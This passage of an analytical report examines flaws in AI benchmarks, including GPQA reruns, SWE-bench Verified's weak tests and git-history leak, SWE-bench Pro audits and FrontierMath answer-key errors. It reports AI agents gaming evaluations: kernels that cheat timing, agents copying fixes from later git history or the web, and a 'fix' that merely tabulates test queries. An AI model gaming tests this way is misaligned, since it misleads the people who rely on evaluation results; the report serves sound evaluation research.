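Epoch's data could probably support a more sensitive test. If the standard errors correctly measured the chance variation in these eight differences, about a third of the differences should exceed one standard error, but none does. The likely reason is that the standard errors include variation from the choice of test questions. A single run of 198 questions with 73% correct has a standard error of about 3.2 points, which is Epoch's figure for Claude Opus 4.1. Since the developers and Epoch used the same questions, that variation affects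 both scores alike and largely cancels out. Someone with both sides' results for each question could compare the runs question by question and detect smaller differences.

The sample is also favourable because it covers large developers and a benchmark they know others will rerun, whereas HyperWrite was a startup with one product to promote. Results on other benchmarks can differ. When Epoch ran OpenAI's o3 on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, the score was well below the one OpenAI had announced. Still, unlike the claims in the two scandals, GPQA scores published by well-known developers are usually close to what an outsider would get.

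### Errors that survive a rerun

A score can be reproduced and still be misleading. Epoch marked the answers against the same key as the developers, so any mistakes in the key affect both columns of the table. If a model had seen the questions in training, it would do just as well when Epoch ran it. Epoch warns that its comparison would miss any systematic bias in its own method. During the Reflection affair, the Nvidia researcher Jim Fan pointed out that developers can easily raise a benchmark score by training on paraphrased test questions, and an outside rerun would confirm a score raised this way.

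Likewise, anyone who had run Sakana's kernels through the company's original evaluation code would presumably have got the same speed-ups. KernelBench also had faults of its own, some of which were public before Sakana's announcement. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had published a re-evaluation of the benchmark on 14 February, six days before the announcement. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, in which the benchmark's makers describe their repairs, says that METR's filters removed 43 tasks. One type of faulty task was to compute the average of a softmax, an operation that turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. For a list of *n* numbers, the average is always 1/*n*, so a kernel can give the right answer without reading its input.

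To avoid repeating such faults, the lab recommends comparing a kernel's measured time with the physical limits of the chip. Multiplying two square matrices with 4,096 rows takes about 2 × 4,096³, or 137 billion, arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100 can do at most about 990 trillion of these per second at the precision in question, so the job must take at least 0.14 milliseconds. If a kernel appears to finish sooner, either the kernel or the timing is wrong, and a reader can tell this without rerunning the test.

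This catches only the most extreme cases. When Hari and colleagues applied a similar limit to kernels from their own system, they found that most of the cheating kernels were too slow to exceed it, and finding the rest required reviewing the code. For one version of the system, the average speed-up was 5.34 times with the cheating kernels included and 2.85 times without them. A second laboratory that repeated the timings without reading the code would have confirmed the 5.34 figure.

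## SWE-bench Verified: known flaws in a benchmark that stayed in use

Getting companies to stop using a flawed benchmark is harder than getting one company to withdraw a claim, because many companies have published scores on the benchmark and any that drops it can no longer compare its scores with its rivals'.

After its release in August 2024, SWE-bench Verified became the standard test of whether AI systems can repair real software. By the summer of 2025, critics had published warnings about most of its weaknesses. OpenAI, which helped create the benchmark, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, but the benchmark's makers still offer it.

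### How the benchmark works

Many free software projects live on GitHub, a website where users report bugs as "issues" and programmers propose changes to the code, called pull requests. A project's maintainers decide which changes to merge. In 2023 a group of researchers collected 2,294 issues that programmers had already fixed, from 12 popular projects written in Python, and called the collection SWE-bench. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure:

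1. An AI agent (a model that can run commands and edit files) gets the text of the issue and the project's code from just before the fix.
2. The agent changes the code without seeing the tests.
3. The harness runs two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone. The other set passes already and should keep passing, which shows that the change has broken nothing else.
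4. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

SWE-bench Verified uses tests to grade bug fixes, and most of its flaws come from how those tests were written. The programmers who originally fixed each bug wrote them to check their own fix, not to grade other people's. As a result, the tests can pass a wrong fix or fail a correct one that works differently.

In 2024, OpenAI and the SWE-bench team tried to remove bad tasks from the benchmark. They had 93 professional developers review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewing each one, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Nearly half of the 500 come from one project, the web framework Django.

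### Wrong fixes that passed

Two preprints from October 2024 reported that some of the fixes that passed SWE-bench's tests were wrong. Both teams read the fixes by hand, which takes so long that one team checked fixes from a single agent and the other from ten. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) automated much of this work in *UTBoost*, which they presented at ACL, a refereed conference on language technology.

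The researchers had GPT-4o write extra tests for each task, at an average cost of $1.60. They ran these tests on both the reference fix and the agents' fixes, and whenever the two behaved differently, two authors checked the code to decide whether the original tests had been too weak. One task, from a smaller selection called SWE-bench Lite, involved a curve-fitting function that must handle missing values. The original test covered only cases where *x* and *y* were missing together, so an IBM agent passed it with a fix that crashed when only an *x* value was missing.

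In SWE-bench Verified, 26 of the 500 tasks had tests that were too weak. Agents had submitted 584 fixes that passed those tests, and 92 of them were wrong. The harness code that reads test results from the log also had a bug that garbled test names in 271 tasks. Correcting it exposed 79 wrong fixes. With overlaps removed, the two problems accounted for 169 wrong fixes.

Removing 169 wrong fixes changed 11 of the 45 positions on the leaderboard, which Yu and colleagues emphasised, but it lowered scores by an average of only about 0.75 percentage points, or fewer than four fixes per agent. At the top, Amazon's agent lost seven fixes and fell from 55% to 53.6%, while devlo lost three and fell from 54.2% to the same score. Anyone who had picked Amazon's agent for its 0.8-point lead had been misled, but the top agents really were solving about half the tasks.

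The true number of wrong fixes is probably higher, because the method works only on tasks that at least one agent has passed, and GPT-4o will have missed some faults. The study was also slow, correcting the leaderboard of 15 December 2024 but not appearing at the conference until the end of July 2025. Within weeks, the best score was 74.9%. The benchmark's official page on the SWE-bench website mentions neither the stronger tests nor the corrected ranking.

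Critics of the benchmark could be wrong too. One of the October preprints had also objected that some issues are too easy because they contain a suggested fix. Brand and Denain (2025) disagreed in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, because real bug reports often suggest a fix and many projects ask for one.

### Agents that could see the future

Each SWE-bench task came with the project's Git history, a record of every saved version of the code. Consulting earlier versions is legitimate, since human programmers do it too. But the benchmark's makers had copied the projects long after the bugs, so the history also contained later versions, including the one with the fix. Their setup script reset the code to the right date and cut the link to GitHub, which hid the later versions but did not reliably delete them.

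In July 2025 the engineer who ran Epoch AI's evaluations noted in a blog post, published on bayes.net and by Epoch AI, that a model could jump to a future version by its label or search for leftover versions. The engineer judged that this was "unlikely to be a problem currently". This was a side note in a post about shrinking the files needed to run Verified from 189 to 30 gibibytes. Epoch's copies kept the full history because the engineer wanted them to be identical to the official ones.

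In September a researcher at Meta reported on the benchmark's GitHub page that agents were already copying fixes from later versions of the code. In one run, an agent listed the whole history of the testing tool pytest, recognised that a later version had fixed the bug, and applied the same fix.

The maintainers acknowledged the bug and changed the setup. They said they had thought their existing code removed the later versions, and that only recent models had begun to exploit the gap. One of them added that the problem had affected a tiny fraction of agents in a tiny fraction of their runs and left the overall trends unchanged. A reader thought this estimate was probably right but objected that nobody had checked it. The team had described its search as quick and preliminary, and said it had no automatic way to check the existing runs.

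John Yang, one of the benchmark's creators, later wrote a script to check past submissions and posted the results on the SWE-bench (2025) website on 19 November. The script calculated the share of each submission's fixes that contained the reference fix word for word, ignoring comments. The average on Verified was 6.7%, or about 34 of 500 tasks, and the maximum was 13% apart from one outlier. The outlier's rate was 78.7%, but its submitters had apparently uploaded the wrong file, and its rate on the 500 tasks that counted was 3.2%.

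This rules out wholesale copying, but it doesn't answer the reader's objection. An agent that looks up a fix and rewrites a line of it leaves no exact match, and the script checked only the finished fixes, not the agents' recorded commands for signs that they had read the later history. Yang planned to question future submissions with match rates above 20%, but an agent with an ordinary rate of 7% could copy another 12% of the fixes outright, gain up to 12 points and stay under that limit.

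There is no sign that the maintainers reran the old leaderboard scores or marked those that the leak might have affected. The only warning on the official page is that results from versions 1 and 2 of its standard agent are not necessarily comparable, for an unrelated reason. By contrast, Epoch AI re-evaluated key models in February 2026, and it now deletes all later history and blocks network access, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. Scores went up, but Epoch had also improved the agent's tools and raised the token limits in the same upgrade, so the new scores can't show how much the leak had inflated the old ones.

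### Evidence of memorisation

Deleting the history doesn't remove anything a model learned in training. The fixes have been public for years, and one of the October 2024 preprints noted that 94% of SWE-bench's issues were older than the training cut-offs of common models. But a model may not remember answers it had access to, so researchers looked for things it could know only from memory.

One such test is to show a model the text of an issue, without any code, and ask which files the programmers changed. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, June 2025) reported that models did this with up to 76% accuracy on Verified, but below 53% on projects outside SWE-bench.

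Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, repeated the idea in December with two Claude models and two other collections of issues from popular Python projects, BeetleBox and SWE-rebench. The first author was at a secondary school in Ontario, which gives an idea of how little equipment this kind of check requires. The results for Claude 3.5 were:

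| Collection | Named every changed file, from the issue alone | Named at least one, from the issue alone | Named at least one, with a list of the project's files |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65% | 72.8% | 83.6% |
| BeetleBox | 12.2% | 43% | 68.6% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17.4% | 34.9% | 87.2% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12% | 34% | 74% |

The abstract leads with the first column, where Claude does five times as well on Verified as on BeetleBox (the ratio is similar for Claude 3.7), but I would put more weight on the second column.

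The number of files in a fix affects the results in the first column, because naming all five files is harder than naming one. On BeetleBox, Claude often found some of the files but not all, which suggests that fixes there tend to involve more files. In the second column, Claude still did about twice as well on Verified as on the other collections. When given a list of files to choose from, it did slightly better on the January issues than on Verified, although Prathifkumar and colleagues write that the results on Verified are always significantly better.

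So Claude had information about these projects that wasn't in the prompt. It may have memorized the particular fixes, or it may just have learned how Django's code is organized. Either would raise its score, but only memorizing the fixes is contamination in the strict sense.

### OpenAI's audit

OpenAI published stronger evidence on 23 February 2026. It selected 138 tasks, 27.6% of the benchmark, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138:

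- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that the issue didn't mention. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that gave the function any other name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered more than the issue did. One Verified task described a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

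OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of the tasks it examined, or 82 tasks, but it deliberately chose tasks that a strong model had failed, so that rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, 16.4% of the benchmark would be faulty, and any faults among them would raise that figure.

Even this minimum is well above the 5% to 10% error rate that Brand and Denain estimated in June 2025 and called relatively low. They reviewed 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five agents had solved and judged 14 (35%) invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gives about 30 faulty tasks, or 6% of the benchmark, and they allowed for some more among the tasks that only one or two agents had solved. Both teams started from tasks that models failed, so selection probably doesn't explain why one found 35% and the other 59.4%. The engineers may have had a different idea of what a solver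 can reasonably infer from an issue.

To test for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 was given the solutions, so another model checked that it had not revealed them. All three models could reproduce some of the fixes or task descriptions in detail. Given only a task's ID number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix, including the line numbers. OpenAI published examples but did not report how many tasks each model had memorized, so the size of the effect is unknown.

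When a test accepts only one way of fixing a bug, a model that remembers the original fix has a large advantage over one that works out its own. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and on one of them its written reasoning mentioned a parameter from a later version of Django. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left about 95 tasks unsolved, not many more than the 82 with known faults. OpenAI concluded that further gains would increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark, stopped reporting scores and recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro.

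### What the maintainers would have merged

A fix can pass sound tests and still be rejected by a real project's maintainers. In March 2026 METR published a study in which four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 fixes by AI agents, covering 95 tasks. The maintainers did not know which fixes came from AI and which from people. METR concluded that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests.

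Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human fixes, all of which had previously been merged. They accepted only 68%. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted would get an adjusted score of 34 / 68 = 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24.2 percentage points below the test scores, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment.

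The 68% baseline is rather uncertain. It comes from only 47 human fixes, so chance alone could move it by about 13 points either way, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. A model with a raw rate of 34% would get an adjusted score of 62% if the true baseline were 55%, and 42% if it were 81%. The unadjusted gap doesn't depend on the baseline, but using it means holding AI to a standard that a third of the human fixes failed.

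Some of the rejected fixes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and others were merely badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Fixes rejected for style are a reason not to read a score of 60% as "resolves 60% of real issues", but they aren't errors in the benchmark, which was never presented as a measure of style. METR says its results don't demonstrate a limit on what agents can do, because the agents had one attempt, while human programmers get feedback and revise their work.

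The study has other limits. The maintainers reviewed old code without their usual automatic checks, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR also assumed that maintainers would have rejected every fix that failed the tests. A small check gave some support for this, since maintainers would have accepted a failing fix on only one of 27 issues, but the issues were not a random sample. If OpenAI is right about the faulty tests, the true gap may be somewhat smaller. An earlier METR study (2025) of 18 harder tasks from two projects also found that working code often wasn't ready to use.

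### The replacement had the same problems

Scale AI built SWE-bench Pro to be harder and less contaminated than Verified. Its public part has 731 tasks in several programming languages. By Scale AI's count, the best models at first solved about 23% of these tasks, compared with more than 70% on Verified. Within eight months, the top score on Pro was 80.3%.

Some of that rise came from looking up the answers. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes a 2026 audit by Cursor, a company that sells an AI code editor. Cursor had an AI model read the records of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8, one for each task. In 57% of them the agent had found the fix on the public web, and in 9% it had dug it out of the Git history. Of the successful runs, 63% had retrieved the fix. Cursor then reran the benchmark with the history removed and the internet almost entirely blocked:

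| Model | Standard setup | Strict setup | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% | −14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own) | 74.7% | 54.0% | −20.7 |

The 63% overstates how much Opus depended on retrieval. It solved about 637 tasks in the standard setup and retrieved the fix for about 400 of them, but it solved only about 103 fewer when it could no longer retrieve fixes. It could apparently have solved roughly three quarters of the 400 without retrieval.

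Cursor has a commercial interest in the audit. It sells a model that competes with Opus, and it uses the audit to promote its own benchmark, CursorBench, whose tasks come from private code that outsiders can't inspect. But the main result is more believable because Cursor reported that its own model had the largest drop in the study, which it had reason to keep quiet about. The weakest part is the AI auditor, since Jain gives no figure for how often it misjudged a run, though the reruns don't depend on it.

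Judging by the audit, the estimate the SWE-bench maintainers gave the previous September was probably right, even though they hadn't done the work to back it up. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, lost less than one point in the strict setup. If it gained so little from open access to both the history and the web, the agents of 2025 probably didn't gain much from the history alone.

However, their repair did not reach Cursor, whose copies of the task files predated it. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*, published by the AI developer Poolside in May 2026, describes weaknesses of this kind in the official versions of all four agent benchmarks Poolside used. Poolside removed the leaked history from its copies and sent the repairs to the benchmarks' maintainers.

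On 8 July OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, its researchers had screened all 731 tasks with an automated filter and examined the 286 it flagged. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4%), while a separate review, with five engineers per task, found 249 (34.1%). Both percentages are shares of the whole benchmark, unlike the 59.4% for Verified. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its rankings because some models were copying solutions from the project history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

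A repaired version with 642 tasks followed, after 404 hours of work. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) checked 100 of those tasks and found that 23 still accepted an incorrect fix. One of these fixes was just a table of the 16 queries that the tests used. The figure measures how many tasks an agent could cheat on, not how often agents do. The auditors also supplied stronger tests for all 23.

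### How long it took

The delay between a public warning and a response is easier to measure than a detection rate, and it indicates how long people kept using scores after someone had shown they were unsound.

| Flaw in SWE-bench Verified | First public warning | Maintainers' repair | From warning to OpenAI's exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fixes pass | October 2024 | No sign of one | 16 months |
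| Models may have trained on the fixes | October 2024 | Not possible for a fixed public set | 16 months |
| Correct fixes still fail | June 2025 | No sign of one | 8 months |
| Agents can read later fixes | July 2025 | September 2025, with more cleanup in early 2026 | 7 months |

The two October 2024 warnings were about the full SWE-bench, from which OpenAI had selected the Verified tasks two months earlier. The dates are those of the earliest known warnings, so the real delays may be longer.

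The maintainers fixed the history leak fastest, about two months after the first warning and soon after the second. The first, in July, was a side note in a post about file sizes and described the leak only as a possibility. The second, in September, included examples of agents exploiting the leak, and its author filed it where the maintainers handle bugs. The leak was also easy to fix without changing the tasks or the old scores. Stronger tests would have lowered scores that companies had already advertised, and no repair to the benchmark can remove what a model has already learned from its training data.

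OpenAI's exit is only one possible end point for measuring the delay. Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still publishes scores on it. The official page still recommends it for "reliable evaluation", so the delay has not ended for anyone who relies on that page.

Some of the delay was reasonable. When the best agents solved 55% of the tasks, they were failing 225, and most of those failures were probably their own. At 74.9%, the best score in August 2025, they were failing about 125, and the 82 faulty tasks could have accounted for much of that. The faults had been there from the start but mattered much more once models got close to the ceiling. By that standard, OpenAI was perhaps six months late rather than sixteen. It gave up on SWE-bench Pro after only 135 days, partly because it already knew what to look for and had AI agents to help search.

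## FrontierMath: errors in a private benchmark that outsiders could not inspect

Outsiders could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because its tasks and tests were public. Epoch AI keeps nearly all of FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark, secret so that AI models can't learn the answers. In June 2026 Epoch announced that 42% of the problems had contained errors, which it had found itself about a year and a half after the launch. Outsiders could read only about a dozen of the 350 problems.

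### Why the problems are secret

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced the benchmark in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had written original problems that typically take an expert hours or days. A script marks only the final answer, which is usually a large number or a complicated mathematical object, so a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. The best models of the time solved under 2% of the problems.

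This format makes secrecy important because a model that has seen the answer to a problem can get full marks without doing any mathematics, and the script can't detect this.

Keeping the problems secret protects them only partly. Anyone who tests a model on a developer's servers has to send the questions to that developer. For data security, Epoch ran one of DeepSeek's models through a different provider. Published work can also make a secret problem easier to solve. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about and that let the model skip much of the work.

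Because FrontierMath is private, an outsider who sees a score of 30% can't check the answer key or find out which problems the model failed and whether they were hard.

### From 5% to 42%

Epoch published four estimates of the error rate:

| Date of estimate | Share of problems with errors | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | About 5% | Second reviews of a random sample |
| At release, as Epoch recalled it in October 2025 | 7% | Epoch's estimate for the whole benchmark |
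| 11 May 2026 | About a third | Flags from an AI-assisted review |
| 12 June 2026 | 42% | The corrected version, after human review |

The last figure comes from the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, so 147 of the 350 were faulty. The rate was similar in Tiers 1–3, the easier part of the benchmark (128 of 300, or 43%), and in Tier 4, the research-level part (19 of 50, or 38%). But Epoch removed 7 of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4 and only 5 of the 128 in the lower tiers, so the Tier 4 problems were apparently harder to repair.

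The 42% figure would mean little if it included typing mistakes. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) defined a faulty problem as one with a fatal ambiguity in its wording or an error in its answer key or checking script. Epoch called the 2026 errors "small but critical", which suggests a similar standard. According to a secondhand commentary, *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, many were lost signs, off-by-one errors or correct ideas copied incorrectly into the checking code, and GPT-5.5 reportedly helped find them.

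Epoch has described the audit only in outline. An AI-assisted review flagged problems, and people then checked them. Epoch said in its May notice, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, that it believed most of the flags were valid. The final count was about 30 problems more than a third of the benchmark, so either the human reviewers also found errors themselves or the AI was still flagging problems in May.

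*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a similar review of another mathematics benchmark in more detail. An AI-assisted check flagged 16 possible issues, and the organisers emailed the question authors. This led to 12 revisions, most of them minor, and 3 removals. Four more wrong answers were found only when models took the test, and the authors replaced three of them with GPT-5.5 Pro's answers. If Epoch's review also missed errors, 42% is an undercount.

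The first and last figures in the table give a rough detection rate for expert review, which is rarely available. If the problems in the 2024 sample were typical and Epoch applied the same standard both times, the second reviewers found errors in 5% of the problems when 42% had them, so they caught about one faulty problem in eight. The benchmark grew after that sample, and the later problems may have been worse, so the true detection rate could be much higher. But even if the reviewers caught twice that share, expert mathematicians with the solutions in front of them still missed about three quarters of the faulty problems.

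Part of the reason may be that following someone else's solution is much easier than producing one, and a sign error is easy to miss when reading. A strong AI model can attempt every problem from scratch many times. If several attempts agree on an answer that differs from the answer key, the key is worth checking.

### What the errors did to the scores

Epoch AI reported in the June 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief* that scores on the corrected version were higher across the board and that the ranking of models was similar. Claude Fable 5 came first, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

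The brief doesn't say how much any one model gained. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, combines figures from several sources and reports that GPT-5.5 rose from about 35.4% to 72.5% on Tier 4, mostly because of the corrections. The corrections probably explain less of the rise than the post claims. The first score is 17 of the 48 private problems in the old version, and the second is 29 or 30 of the 41 in the new one. Epoch had repaired at most 12 of those 41, so the repairs could have raised GPT-5.5 from 17 to 29 only if it had failed all 12 before and solved all 12 afterwards. Some of the rise probably came from luck or from different settings in the second run.

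Still, the errors had a large effect on what people thought AI could do. In October 2025 Epoch estimated that the models of the day could solve at most 70% of Tiers 1–3, however often they tried. It cautiously allowed 10% for faulty problems and concluded that the remaining 20% or so were beyond the models' reach. With 43% faulty, errors could account for the entire unsolved 30%.

By then, models had collectively solved 165 of the 290 private problems in those tiers, but only between 162 and 172 were sound. Either models had solved nearly every sound problem at least once, or they were getting credit for some of the faulty ones. The second is more likely, since a model can sometimes guess what a garbled question was meant to ask and give the answer in the key.

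FrontierMath's errors made AI look worse than it was. A score of 30% on a very hard test was not surprising, so critics had little reason to check it. In the MIT, Reflection and Sakana cases, the errors made AI look better than it was, and the impossible-looking scores attracted critics.

### What outsiders caught

Outsiders could at least read the sample problems. In March 2025 a former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad pointed out, in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, that the first one made no sense as worded. It defined a proportion as the size of a set divided by the number of primes up to some limit, but the set was probably infinite. The critic said that spotting this took five minutes and that apparently nobody had reported it in the four months since publication. The problem's author thanked the critic but objected that "non-sense" was too strong for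 the whole problem, because models had apparently understood what it was supposed to say. Epoch fixed the formula.

Epoch AI fixed an error in another public problem in January 2026, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Several models had answered 281718171540, which was correct for the question as written but not for the one its author intended.

So at least two of the dozen public problems had been faulty. An outsider could have taken this as only weak evidence that 7% was too low, because even at that rate, a random dozen would include two or more faulty problems about a fifth of the time.

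The four-month wait is a reason not to assume that publishing everything would have exposed the errors quickly. MMLU, the general-knowledge test, has been public for years, yet *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that researchers were still finding wrong answers in its key this December, after running 12 models on 5,406 of the questions.

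Epoch could compare each model's answers with the key, which no outsider could do. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that, while testing GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026, Epoch noticed faults in two Tier 4 problems, one in the marking and one in the wording. It corrected the scores of five models and recorded the change with a date, as it later did for the full audit. Recording corrections openly is much better practice than making unannounced edits, as OpenAI did with its Astra figures.

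One other organisation, OpenAI, could have made the same comparison. It had the solutions to most of the problems, and its models lost points whenever Epoch's script marked their right answers wrong. Epoch doesn't mention any report from OpenAI in its notices.

### OpenAI's funding and access

Contributors and readers learned late that OpenAI had this access. The November 2024 announcement did not originally mention the company. On 20 December, OpenAI unveiled its o3 model with a record score on FrontierMath, and a new version of Epoch's paper acknowledged OpenAI's support the same day. In January, an Epoch contractor writing as meemi on the forum LessWrong drew attention to the arrangement and complained that mathematicians had written problems without knowing about it. The contractor also quoted a news report's statement that the problems were unpublished so that AI companies couldn't train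 on them.

Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had a large fraction of the problems and solutions and had agreed only verbally not to train on them. Besiroglu also said that Epoch could verify results independently using a set of problems that OpenAI had not seen.

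Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then gave a fuller account. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. The contract required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before naming it publicly. Epoch asked before the November launch but got permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. However, the contract had not stopped Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was paying. Epoch was also still finalising the independent set of 50 problems, for which OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions.

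Informal scrutiny worked quickly and well here, but the critic had worked for Epoch and was raising a conflict of interest, an objection that didn't require seeing any of the benchmark's math problems.

Whether the access helped OpenAI is harder to say. The held-back solutions allow a partial test, because a model that had memorised answers should do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives these scores for GPT-5.4 Pro:

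| Part of the benchmark | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch held the solutions back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

Epoch found neither difference statistically significant, and they point in opposite directions. This makes wholesale memorisation less likely, but the test is not very sensitive. The ten-point gap in the first row has a 95% range of roughly −5 to +25 points, which is compatible with a real advantage of 15 or 20 points. The comparison would also miss any benefit from OpenAI using the problems to decide which training methods worked best, because that would improve its models' scores in both columns alike.

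The audit adds some evidence in OpenAI's favour, because scores rose when Epoch corrected the answer key. A model that had memorised the official answers would have repeated the wrong ones and lost points after the correction.

### The gap in o3's score

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that o3 solved more than 25% of FrontierMath. In April 2025, two days after the model's public release, Epoch reported a score of about 10%.

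The gap between OpenAI's and Epoch's scores for o3 has several innocent explanations. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* quotes OpenAI's Mark Chen as saying at the launch that the higher figure came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model had far more computing power to spend on each problem. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that OpenAI's December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch's. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a better scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and check its work), or that the difference might have come from the problems, since OpenAI had tested o3 on 180 and Epoch on a later set of 290.

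The change of problems can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means o3 solved 45. Even if it had failed every problem Epoch added later, it would have scored 15.5% on the set of 290, or 12% if ten of the problems it solved had moved to the public set.

Extra computing power is the better explanation, and some direct evidence for it comes from a smaller model, o3-mini. It scored 32% in OpenAI's test and 11% in Epoch's. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, had seen the written reasoning behind the higher score. In a comment on the LessWrong post about the sample problem, Glazer wrote that the reasoning was extremely long, that the model often caught its own mistakes, and that Epoch was fairly sure the public could not get such results from the model.

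OpenAI's score was probably real, but the o3 that the public could use did not solve a quarter of these problems. Epoch deserves credit for publishing a result that embarrassed the company that had paid for the benchmark. But only OpenAI and Epoch could run the full test, so everyone else had to trust them on both scores.

### Would bound auditors have helped?

One compromise is to show the private problems to independent auditors who agree to keep them confidential. FrontierMath's history suggests that this would help less with wrong answers than one might hope. The mathematicians who did the second reviews in 2024 already read the problems in confidence. They worked for Epoch, but there is no evidence that they hid anything, so being independent would not have made them better at finding errors such as dropped minus signs.

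Suppose 7% of the problems in the corrected version are still faulty, and an auditor checks 40 problems at random. An auditor who spots every fault has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. An auditor who spots one fault in eight, like the reviewers of 2024, has about a 30% chance and will probably report no faults. AI tools would help now, but they would have helped little in early 2025, when the best public models solved about a tenth of the problems.

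Auditors would have been more useful for the disputes about OpenAI. Without having to solve research-level mathematics, they could have confirmed what the company had access to, compared o3's results on the old and new problems, and read the logs.

However, Epoch can't show OpenAI's FrontierMath problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission, so OpenAI, which has the most at stake, could refuse an audit. Readers would also have to trust the auditor's methods. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) examined a different kind of audit, which rewords test questions to check whether a benchmark measures what it should. It found that the conclusions could result from technical details that aren't visible in the reported numbers. Epoch has begun to audit other people's benchmarks through a programme called Benchmark Reviews, announced in October (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*),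 but it can hardly be the independent auditor of its own.

Epoch and OpenAI could publish the 12 removed problems without spoiling any still in use, and outsiders could then judge what Epoch had counted as a critical error. Glazer has gone further, doubting whether FrontierMath's secrecy is worth the trouble and suggesting collecting perhaps 30 new problems a month, testing every model on them at once and then publishing them. Outsiders could then check the problems while the scores were still news, but someone would have to keep writing good problems, and scores from different months would be comparable only if the problems were equally hard.

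In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark that has no answer key. Its 68 problems were all unsolved as of August and are written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A model trained before then can't have memorised a solution, and the problems don't have to be secret. Translating a problem into Lean could still introduce a mistake, but mathematicians outside Epoch can compare the translation with the original. A benchmark made only of unsolved problems can't measure the ability of weaker models, though, because nearly all of them will score zero.

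## The Illusion of Thinking and Humanity's Last Exam: when the critique is itself disputed

In most of the cases so far, the critics were right about the main fault. But famous cases in which a claim collapsed are poor evidence of critics' precision, meaning how often their allegations are right. Two disputes from the summer of 2025 are more useful because other people checked the critics' work.

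A reply to "The Illusion of Thinking", a paper by Apple researchers, was right about one puzzle and mostly wrong about another, and the reply's author had meant it as a joke. The research organisation FutureHouse reported that 29% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam conflicted with published evidence. The benchmark's makers put the error rate at 18%.

### What the Apple researchers reported

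Reasoning models are language models that write out a long chain of working before they answer. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested several of them on four kinds of puzzle that an experimenter can make harder one piece at a time. Two of the puzzles became the centre of the dispute:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of N disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2^N − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.
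- In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat had two seats for two or three pairs and three seats for more.

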